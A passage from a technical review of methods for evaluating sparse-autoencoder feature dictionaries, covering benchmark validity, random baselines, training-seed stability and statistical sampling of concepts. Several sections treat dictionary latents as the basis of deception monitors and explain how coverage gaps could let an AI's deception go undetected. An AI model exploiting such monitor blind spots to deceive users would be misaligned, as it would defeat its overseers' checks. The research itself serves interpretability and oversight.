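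The best SAE had a true F1 of about 0.88, while dense probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Part of this gap arises because the probes learned from labels and had a threshold tuned for each feature, whereas an SAE latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero.

### Do the scores follow true quality?

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, five designs at seven levels of sparsity each, and built artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tests. A probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is on, or whether either of two features is on. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and MCC. Its columns are ordered by the number of latents used, from smallest to largest: 1, 4 and 16 for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

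| Metric | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing does fairly well here. But Chanin uses a generous rule, counting a metric as valid if it follows either MCC or the true F1. Probing for one common feature with k = 16 correlates at −0.22 with F1. F1 penalises latents that fire too often, while MCC and a probe that can set its own threshold do not. F1 is therefore more relevant for someone who wants to use a latent as a deception alarm.

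Chanin tested SCR on a perfect dictionary, which had the exact directions and activities of the 4,096 most common features. With ten latents zeroed, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A plausible reason is that a perfect dictionary uses only one latent for the unwanted feature, so the test also zeroes nine unrelated latents, which damages the classifier. An SAE that had spread the feature over ten latents would lose less. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative as the number of zeroed latents grows. The original SAEBench results used 20 zeroed latents, where the correlation is still positive.

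Probing has a different weakness, a ceiling effect. With k = 16, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on single common features, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The remaining differences in accuracy between SAEs are in the third decimal place, and on a real model they would be indistinguishable from noise. Psychologists drop test items that nearly everyone passes for the same reason.

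Chanin also damaged a real Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its directions, so that each latent fired at the right times but wrote the wrong vector into the reconstruction. Scores on both kinds of probing and on automated interpretability barely changed, because these metrics never use the directions. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, SCR from 0.21 to zero, and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, not much above its noise. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. That seems right for ranking SAEs, but dropping them would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six metrics that can detect wrong directions.

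### Can probing detect a known gap?

SynthSAEBench should be ideal for testing whether a metric reveals missing features, because most of its features have no latent. Chanin included probing tasks on features outside the 4,096 most common, assuming that the SAEs had not learned them. The paper only plots accuracy on these tasks, but it gives the correlations with true quality as numbers. For single missing features, the correlation with MCC was between 0.01 and 0.23.

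Chanin counts the near-zero correlation as a success, since a better dictionary shouldn't score higher on features it doesn't contain. But the correlation doesn't show that the scores were low. If every SAE were 95% accurate on the missing features, the correlation could still be zero, and a researcher looking at the accuracies would conclude that the dictionaries covered those features. Testing whether probing detects a gap requires comparing accuracy on missing features with accuracy on present ones.

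A probe is likely to be accurate on some features that the dictionary lacks. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for London but none for Croydon, one of its boroughs. The London latent fires on all texts about Croydon and on 5% of other texts. In a test with 100 texts about Croydon and 100 others, a probe that predicts "Croydon" whenever the London latent fires will be right 195 times out of 200. The test would reveal that the Croydon latent is missing only if the other texts were also about London.

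More than half of the missing features in SynthSAEBench are like Croydon in that their parents are among the 4,096 most common features. Chanin found signs of this problem in two variants of the benchmark, one in which features occurred more often and one in which their strengths varied more. In these variants, the correlation for single missing features rose to between 0.67 and 0.73. Chanin attributes this to the probe's ability to detect a missing feature through latents for features that tend to occur with it. A dictionary can therefore get good probing scores even if it has general concepts but lacks the specific ones beneath them.

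### How far can synthetic results go?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Every feature in it is a direction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive. They had to guess the number of features, their frequencies and how they are related, and some of these guesses could make the artificial problem harder than the real one. Random directions may also be a poor imitation of the directions a language model learns.

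Success on artificial features transfers even less well to language models. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 of their artificial features equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs had no comparable advantage over partly random baselines. The researchers concluded that the earlier success was an artefact of the simple setup.

The evidence on the metrics is limited, because Chanin trained only five SAEs on each of three variants of SynthSAEBench. Across the original benchmark and these variants, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, which Chanin treats as a serious failure. The correlation for single-feature probing ranged from 1.00 to zero, and Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between MCC and sparsity. With only five SAEs, neither low value is strong evidence against its metric. Automated interpretability and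 RAVEL need real text and a real model, so nobody can validate them on a synthetic benchmark.

SCR also gives odd results on Gemma, so the case against it is stronger than any one of these results suggests. The support for probing is weaker than it looks because it comes from artificial tasks about features that are either on or off, whereas many of the 113 real tasks concern judgements such as whether an action is morally acceptable.

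### How well do partly random dictionaries score?

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad dictionary would score. Chanin gave a Gemma Scope SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold to keep the usual number of latents active. With k = 5, both kinds of probing were still about 74% accurate on this SAE, compared with 86% and 88% on the real one. The useful range of these metrics therefore starts at about 74%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

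Korznikov and colleagues built stronger baselines by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values. These are their averages over three runs for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions held near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
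| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Their abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. These two scores come from different baselines, and each baseline trails the SAE on the other test, by a wide margin on RAVEL. Across all their models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference.

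The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. An SAE with frozen directions still trains its encoder, and probing depends only on the encoder, as Chanin's shuffled SAE showed. In the SAE that stays near its random start, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying this close to any of the 73,728 starting directions is practically zero. But a latent can move towards a feature without starting near it. For example, a latent made of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a true feature at right angles to that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

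Korznikov and colleagues tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which by the same calculation still allows a similarity of about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68. So an SAE can do respectably on these tests with directions far from any clean feature. The results support their recommendation to report every score next to a random baseline, but don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

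### Why do two training runs find different features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Chanin, found that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is trained again from a different random start. If a dictionary listed a model's real features, one might expect two training runs on the same data to find the same ones. The low overlap could mean that most latents are arbitrary products of training, or that each dictionary captures a different part of a much larger set of real features.

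Two SAE dictionaries can have low overlap even if every latent in both matches a real feature. Suppose a model has 10,000 features that are equally easy to learn, and each of two SAEs learns a random 3,000 of them perfectly. Each dictionary misses 70% of the features, and about 900 features will be in both, or 30% of each dictionary.

Real SAEs, however, tend to learn common features rather than a random selection, so two runs should find many of the same ones and overlap more than in this example. An overlap of 30% is therefore harder to explain by incomplete coverage alone. SAEs may also learn false features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data. When all the features were equally common and there were enough latents for all of them, three SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One design matched only 3 of the 3,200.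 Two such dictionaries would probably have little in common because both would be wrong.

Two dictionaries can also disagree when they cover the same thing. If a concept lies on a circle, one run might place four latents 90 degrees apart and another might place its four halfway between those. The closest pairs would have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which a strict matching rule would reject, although both sets cover the circle equally well. Factor analysis has the same ambiguity, since different rotations of the factors fit the data equally well.

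Agreement between dictionaries also doesn't show that a feature is real. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so two dictionaries could both have a latent for "starts with S" that fails to fire on "short". Psychologists see the same problem when response habits make people's answers consistent without making them accurate.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of all of these, in unknown proportions. The proportions matter a great deal for coverage. If the runs are complementary, combining several dictionaries could cover more of the model. If most of the latents that fail to recur are false, it would mainly add latents that don't correspond to anything. Either way, a concept's absence from a single dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

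### Defining the goal before choosing the metrics

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have kept adding metrics without first deciding what a dictionary is for. Their answer is that latents should serve as "atomic interpretable units", the basic parts in which people explain what a model did. Ideally, latents and concepts would correspond one to one. From this they derive five requirements:

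- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- Each latent stands for a single concept.
- No latent is unused.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

This resembles the first step in building a psychological test, which is to define the construct before writing any items. It also makes some trade-offs explicit. For example, a dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must omit or merge some concepts.

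Zhang and Wang then evaluated more than 600 SAEs, focusing on dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total activity. To test whether a latent stands for one concept, they gave a language model a description of the latent and three texts that activated it weakly, moderately and strongly. The language model had to rank the texts by how strongly they activated the latent, and guessing would give the right order one time in six. It ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and they didn't find it in two of the seven SAE designs.

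Latents in the dominant quarter also had about 1.6 times the average number of near-duplicates, which are other latents whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to theirs. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but they measure how active a latent is, not how much effect it has. In the Claude 3 Sonnet example, most of the ten most active latents weren't among the ten that mattered most to the answer.

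Their most useful finding for coverage is what they call feature sharding, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in total but only 7 times together, yet their directions have a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the activation raised the model's preference for the same next word by a similar amount. Counting latents would therefore overestimate the number of different directions in such a dictionary. A catalogue test that looks for a single match could also miss a concept whose occurrences are split among several shards.

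The framework is weakest on the second requirement, that every concept has a latent. Zhang and Wang don't say which concepts a model has or how finely to divide them, and they acknowledge that for language models nobody can observe the full set. They therefore measure completeness by reconstruction error, which barely changes when a rare concept is missing.

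## How could a better battery be built, and what would a clean result prove?

Researchers have mostly tested dictionaries on concepts that were easy to list or label, such as London boroughs, chess pieces and the topics of existing datasets. A psychologist building a test would first define the domain and then sample items from it. No published study appears to apply this whole procedure to feature dictionaries, though several of its steps exist separately, some of them only for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a five-dimension framework for evaluating interpretability claims of every kind, not just those about feature dictionaries.

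In the table, "inferred" means that a step follows from practice elsewhere, but apparently nobody has published it for dictionaries.

| Step | Status for feature dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Define the domain | Partly done: studies name their model, layer and text |
| Draw a blueprint of concepts | Inferred from psychological practice |
| Admit only concepts the model represents | Done for board games and first letters |
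| Include concepts known to be absent | Done on artificial data, inferred for real models |
| Hide the items from developers | Inferred from the rule that tests should be independent of test-takers |
| Analyse the items statistically | Done for language models, inferred for dictionaries |
| Sample at random and report error bounds | Inferred from standard statistics |
| Check scores against a network of predictions | Proposed for language models, inferred for dictionaries |

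### Defining the domain

A dictionary describes one layer of one model, and its latents depend on the text researchers ran through the model, so a coverage claim has to name the layer, the model and the text. For example, it should specify "layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, on conversations with users" rather than just "Gemma 2". The layer also affects which test items are fair. Gemma 2 2B moves information about a word's first letter to another token by about layer 17, so a dictionary for a later layer shouldn't be penalized for not representing that information on the word itself.

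The choice of text determines which concepts a dictionary can separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the recorded activations, no method that only learns to reconstruct those activations can reliably tell the features apart without further assumptions. Suppose every French text in a sample is a recipe and every recipe is in French. One latent for "French recipe" then reconstructs the activations as well as separate latents for French and for recipes would, and the dictionary would pass tests for both concepts on the same texts. To distinguish the two cases, the domain must also include French contracts and English recipes.

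The definition should also specify what counts as a pass, and the test should apply the same rule to a baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a model that describes places on Earth. It counts how many of 159 known classes have at least one matching feature, with a pass mark of 0.60 on a version of AUC that accepts matches in either direction. The best SAE covered 146 classes (92%), while the model's raw numbers covered 151. The paper also warns against crediting each feature only with its single best class. The few raw numbers could then cover at most one class each, which would give the SAEs an artificial advantage.

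### Drawing the blueprint

Earlier tests suggest that three properties of a concept affect whether a dictionary captures it: its kind, how general it is, and how often it occurs. Judgements and comparisons had some of the largest lasting gaps in the probing results, absorption makes general latents fail on specific cases, and rare chemical elements seldom had latents. A blueprint for the battery could cross all three properties. The entries below are examples, and researchers would have to check the frequencies on their own text.

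| Kind of concept | General, common | General, rare | Specific, common | Specific, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A city | A siege weapon | London | Croydon |
| Form of the text | Computer code | A fixed verse form | A Python function | A limerick |
| Judgement or comparison | A claim is false | An argument is circular | An arithmetic answer is wrong | Two dates in a contract conflict |
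| The assistant's conduct | Declining a request | Deceiving the user | Asking for missing information | Deceiving the user about money |

Researchers can decide which of two concepts is more general by using a definition from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026). One concept is the parent of another if the presence of the second typically implies the presence of the first, as a tennis racket implies tennis. A parent is therefore normally at least as common as its child, so rare general concepts have to come from less common subjects.

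The definition also provides items that test two concepts together. Whenever the child latent, "tennis racket", is active, the parent latent, "tennis", should be active too, and its activity should tend to rise with the child's. Grandien and colleagues use the second condition to detect a soft form of absorption, in which the parent still fires but grows weaker as the child grows stronger. In SAEs for image models, they found that both forms of absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies.

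A battery should score a general concept separately on each of its specific cases. If a tenth of all deceptive answers concern money, a deception latent could miss all of them and still have an overall recall of 0.9.

### Deciding which concepts to admit

A dictionary shouldn't fail a test item because the model lacks the concept. Templeton and colleagues checked that Claude 3 Sonnet could list the London boroughs, and Karvonen and colleagues checked that linear probes could recover the chess board. Neither kind of check is enough for a general battery, because a model may name the boroughs using information held at a layer the dictionary doesn't cover, and a probe may detect a property that even an untrained network passes along from its input.

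*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends randomising parts of the SAE and, as a separate control, the model it describes, because the two controls test different explanations for apparent success. If an SAE with random parts passes an item, the item is too easy. If a probe on a model with random weights does as well as one on the trained model, the item is weak evidence of what the model learned. A strict rule would admit a concept only if a probe on the trained model clearly beats one on a copy with random weights, and removing the concept's direction changes the model's output on a task that needs the concept.

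The texts for each item need the same care. The survey recommends difficult negative examples, which for Croydon would be texts about other London boroughs. It also recommends controls that vary only what the claim allows to vary. For example, a latent for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking it when the words change, while a latent for one particular word need not. Klotz and colleagues came close to such controls with pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute.

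Strict admission rules also shrink the domain that the battery tests. A rule based on a linear probe would reject two features that the model stores as their difference, along with many judgements on which probes do poorly. Suppose 40 of 60 candidate judgements fail the rule and the dictionary passes 19 of the other 20. Its 95% score then applies to only a third of the candidates. A battery should therefore include a count of the candidates rejected in each cell of the blueprint.

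### Planting gaps and hiding the items

Researchers need known gaps to test whether a battery detects gaps. On artificial data, they can use features that the SAEs had no room to learn. This control exposed a further problem with TPP, the test that zeroes the latents for one class and measures the damage to each class's probe. Chanin found that, with 100 latents zeroed, TPP's correlation with dictionary quality was 0.75 on groups of features the SAEs weren't expected to have learned, but only 0.46 on groups they were expected to have learned.

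On a real model, researchers could create gaps in a dictionary by deleting latents. They would take, say, 50 concepts for which the dictionary passes, delete the latents responsible, retrain the probes on the remaining latents, and count the concepts for which it still passes. Engels and colleagues hid latents in a similar way to test their analysis of reconstruction error, but apparently nobody has used deletion to check a coverage battery.

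The result would allow a correction. Let C be the true share of concepts covered, s the share of covered concepts that pass, and f the share of missing concepts that pass anyway. The battery's pass rate is

P = sC + f(1 − C), so C = (P − f) / (s − f)

Researchers could estimate s, the pass rate for concepts a dictionary contains, from a dictionary built to contain them, like the one Makelov and colleagues made from labelled prompts. They could estimate f, the pass rate for concepts a dictionary lacks, from the deletions. Suppose the dictionary's overall pass rate, P, is 0.90 and s is 0.98. If 40% of the deleted concepts still pass, true coverage is about 86%, but if 85% still pass, it is about 38%. The correction is approximate because an SAE may spread a concept it never learned over its latents differently from a concept whose latents were deleted.

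Developers can also inflate scores without meaning to. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, lists independence between test set and test-taker among the basic conditions for a valid benchmark. A language model can violate this condition if its training data contains the answers. With an SAE, the more likely violation is that developers use the score to choose its design, size and L0. If they try 20 equally good versions and the score has random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring version will score about 1.9 points too high on average.

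An outside group could prevent this by publishing the blueprint and some sample items but keeping the rest private. It could also prepare two independent sets of texts for each concept, using one to select latents and the other to score them. Swapping the sets would show how much the result depends on which texts are used.

### Who is taking the test?

In such a battery, the concepts are the items and the dictionary is roughly the test-taker. The analogy with human testing works well for sampling, because the arithmetic is the same whether a person or a dictionary fails an item, but less well for methods that use differences between test-takers to learn about items.

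One such method is item response theory, which estimates everyone's ability and every item's difficulty from the same table of passes and failures. In its simplest form, which *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes, test-taker i passes item j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θᵢ is ability and bⱼ is difficulty. The probability is 50% when they are equal and 88% when ability is 2 higher. The same paper summarises studies that used this theory to find redundant, mislabelled or ambiguous items in language model benchmarks. For dictionaries, θ would be overall coverage and b would measure how hard a concept is to capture. An item that poor dictionaries pass and good ones fail would deserve inspection, since it may depend on something like the length of the text.

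Item response theory can also detect items that are unusually hard or easy for one group. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares benchmark questions in English with the same questions in other languages, using a set of anchor items to put the difficulties on one scale. An item is suspect if its difficulty shifts more than differences in overall ability would explain. The same test could compare dictionary designs, such as TopK and ReLU SAEs. If a concept were much harder for one design to capture, after allowing for overall coverage, that design's assumptions might be the reason.

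No published study appears to apply item response theory to SAEs, and one practical obstacle is the number of test-takers the method needs. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the precision of the item estimates depends mainly on the number of test-takers, so tens or hundreds of language models give much less precise estimates than a large human sample. SAEs are easy to train in quantity, but they aren't independent. SAEBench's 200 or so SAEs came from seven designs on two models, and many learned from the same activations and differ only in size or sparsity, so a hundred more of the same kind would add little new information.

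Researchers' choice of which SAEs to include can also change reliability. Adding a few broken SAEs that raise the true variance ninefold could increase reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 without making the battery any better at separating two good dictionaries.

Factor analysis has a similar problem. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats benchmark tasks as items and language models as subjects, and looks for a few skills that explain the scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that such factors often reflect model size, because larger models do better at most tasks. Kearns's alternative treats size as influencing capabilities, which in turn influence scores, and allows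 for measurement error. On public leaderboard results, this removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws.

Dictionary size and L0 both influence many of the existing SAE scores, so they would probably produce a general factor in a factor analysis. That factor might be called "coverage" but reflect little more than a high L0. Correlations would suggest that, for example, judgements form a separate dimension from subjects only if they remained after researchers controlled for dictionary size and L0.

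### What can 300 concepts show?

Suppose a group has a list of 20,000 concepts that meet its admission rule. It draws 300 at random, and the dictionary misses 30 of them. The estimated miss rate is 10%, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) = 0.017

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.4 points, so the miss rate for the list is probably between 6.6% and 13.4%.

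If the dictionary misses none of the 300, the same formula gives an error of zero, which can't be right. It's better to find the highest miss rate at which a clean result would still be plausible. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. Even after a clean result, the dictionary could still be missing about 200 of the 20,000 concepts.

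Both figures assume that the group drew each concept separately. Picking 30 families, such as London boroughs, and testing ten concepts in each would take less work, but concepts in the same family tend to pass or fail together. If outcomes within a family correlate at 0.3, the 300 items give about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the margin around 10% grows from 3.4 to about 6.5 percentage points.

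Neither figure applies to concepts outside the list, because those could not have been selected. Suppose the list contains half of everything the model represents. After a clean result, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from zero to about 50%, depending on how much of the other half the dictionary misses. Nobody knows what share of the model's concepts a list contains, so a clean result gives no useful upper bound on the miss rate for the whole model.

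A random sample can also miss a small group of concepts within the list. Suppose 40 of the 20,000 concepts concern the model's own deception, and the dictionary misses all 40 but nothing else. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 55% of the time, so the result would be clean. Using more texts for each concept wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 300 selected concepts more precisely.

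Sampling each cell of the blueprint separately ensures that the battery includes rare groups, but leaves few items in each cell. With 300 concepts spread over 16 cells, each cell has about 19, and a clean result for one cell puts an upper bound of about 15% on its miss rate. Lowering that bound to 1% for every cell would take about 4,800 concepts. For a small but very important group, such as the 40 concepts about deception, it would be better to test every one.

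### Estimating what nobody has seen

At Bletchley Park in the 1940s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a statistical method for estimating what a sample has missed. Biologists now use it to estimate how much genetic variation they would find by sequencing more genomes, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 40 of them belong to species caught only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species caught once by the sample size, which gives 40/1,000, or 4%. The estimate comes from setting aside each butterfly in turn and checking whether its species appears among the other 999. The species is missing in 40 of the 1,000 cases, when the butterfly set aside was the only one of its species.

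The estimate predicts how often new species will turn up, which doesn't determine how many unseen species there are. A 4% chance that the next observation is a new species could come from four unseen species at 1% each, or from 4,000 at 0.001% each.

Each butterfly belongs to one species, but a text can contain many concepts. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) gives an estimator of the same form for this case. If people label 10,000 texts and 500 concepts appear in exactly one text each, the next text should contain 500/10,000 new concepts on average, or one new concept in every 20 texts. This could help researchers judge whether their list of concepts is nearly complete for these texts, although it would count only concepts that the labellers can recognise.

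Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. They multiply the sizes of the catches and divide by the number of animals in both. The same method can be applied to the latents themselves, with each training run as a catch, but it assumes that every feature is equally easy to learn and every latent is real. Both assumptions hold for the two imaginary SAEs that each learned a random 3,000 of 10,000 features and had about 900 in common, so the formula gives the correct total of 3,000 × 3,000 / 900, or 10,000. The estimate is too low if both SAEs are more likely to learn common features, which increases their overlap, and too high if they learn false features, which reduces it.

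No published study appears to use either method on dictionaries. The nearest is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start, and measured how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the others (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent had a match about 75% of the time. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

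Gerasimov and colleagues' results show why counting latents would be misleading. The latents that rarely recurred were less active than the stable ones, and their automatic descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Although these latents differed individually from run to run, together they occupied much the same subspace. The researchers suggest that each run divides this subspace in its own way, much as two sets of latents can cover the same circle at different angles.

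Suppose each of the 96 runs has 1,000 latents that appear in no other run. The Good-Turing estimate for the next run is then 96,000/96, or 1,000 new latents. That forecast could be accurate even if the new latents only divide the same subspace again. A feature too rare for any SAE of this size to learn would not affect the estimate, and more runs of the same kind would not reveal it.

The SAE's settings also matter. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable across runs when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. An estimate of the number of features would therefore change greatly with this setting, even though the model stayed the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) concludes that a dictionary is a practical way to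 divide up activation space rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

### Could a dictionary choose the concepts?

If people can't list all of a model's concepts, an SAE might be able to. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use this approach to look for gaps in benchmarks. They run a benchmark's questions through a language model, add up each latent's activity on each question, and divide by the question's length. A latent's coverage score is the sum of these values over the benchmark, divided by the average sum for all latents. A score of 1 means average coverage, and a score near zero means the benchmark barely covers that latent's concept.

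When the method was applied to ten benchmarks with an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmarks together missed 314 concepts entirely, about 1% of the total. The missing concepts included the requirements for complying with regulations and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. English football was among the best-covered subjects. These results rely on automatic labels for the latents, which can be wrong.

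Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the method can detect gaps only for concepts that the SAE represents. That is acceptable for judging benchmarks, but it would make a coverage test of the same SAE circular. Every test item would come from one of the SAE's latents, so the dictionary would score close to 100% regardless of which concepts it had missed. *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses SAE latents to choose varied training data, has a similar limit. It defines coverage by the SAE's own latents, which makes its measure "exact by construction".

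Taking the items from a second SAE would help somewhat, since it might have latents that the first lacks. But two SAEs of similar size, trained on similar text, probably miss many of the same rare concepts. Using an SAE to check the blueprint is safer. If hundreds of latents never fire on any text in the battery, the battery may have left out part of the domain. But even if every latent fires, the battery could still omit anything that the dictionary omits.

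### Checking the score against other evidence

Even with a well-sampled battery, researchers need evidence that its score measures coverage. To provide such evidence for language model benchmarks, Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. Borsboom's realist standard is hard to meet for a capability such as reasoning in a language model, and Messick's approach is less helpful for defining the capability.

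Freiesleben describes four steps. Researchers specify how abilities should relate to one another, build benchmarks for narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, check whether scores correlate that way across many models, and resolve any conflicts. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the scores don't fit this pattern, Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark before the expected relations, because the design of such benchmarks is still immature.

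A network for dictionary coverage could include these predictions, which are inferences from the earlier evidence:

- Deleting the latents for one concept lowers the score on that concept and leaves unrelated ones alone.
- Larger dictionaries gain mainly on rare concepts.
- For a missed concept, a probe on the reconstruction error does well and a probe on the reconstruction does badly.
- Swapping in reconstructions harms the model's output most on texts where it needs a missed concept.
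- The score doesn't depend on the length or punctuation of the texts.

The first and fourth predictions involve changing the dictionary or the model, which psychologists can seldom do with people. Freiesleben doubts that interpretability can yet isolate the causes of something as broad as reasoning. Experiments can go further towards answering a much narrower question, such as whether a dictionary captures "the text is French", but they can't correct a bad list of concepts. If every test in the network uses the same named concepts, the results could agree perfectly without showing whether the dictionary captures any others.

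Tests can also agree with one another but fail to predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The answers stayed fairly consistent when the researchers reworded the questions, but much less so when they reversed the order of the options. Scores on the questionnaires also correlated with one another as theory predicts. The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models that scored higher for sexism or racism tended to show less of that bias in these tasks.

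Jung and colleagues left out alpha and factor analysis because it is unclear what a proper sample of language models would be. The same doubt applies to SAEs. Their main result also suggests a check that correlations between batteries can't replace. Researchers could build a deception monitor from each of 20 dictionaries, plant known lies in the model's answers, and see whether monitors built from dictionaries with better deception scores catch more of the lies. If they don't, the battery shouldn't guide the choice of a monitor, however reliable its scores are.

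### Concepts that have no name

Every row of the blueprint consists of concepts that people can describe, but a model may also use concepts that they can't. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) gives some idea of how little existing labels cover. It sampled 640 latents in each of three settings, from SAEs for image models, and found that 50, 211 and 368 of them carried over to all four other training runs. The object labels in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, weren't enough to establish whether these latents kept their meaning, because only 3 to 65 of the 640 matched an object well enough. Some of the others may have meanings that the labels leave out, and some may have no clear meaning.

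Researchers can avoid having to name concepts by sampling text instead. They could pick 300 tokens at random, replace the activation at each one with the dictionary's reconstruction, and check whether the model's prediction changes noticeably. If it never did, the same 1% upper bound would apply to the share of tokens where the replacement noticeably changes the prediction, including tokens where the model uses a concept nobody has named.

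This is a form of the reconstruction test, so a clean result wouldn't show that people can understand the latents. And if the model uses an unnamed concept on one token in a million, a random sample of 300 tokens has only a 0.03% chance of including a token where the model uses it.
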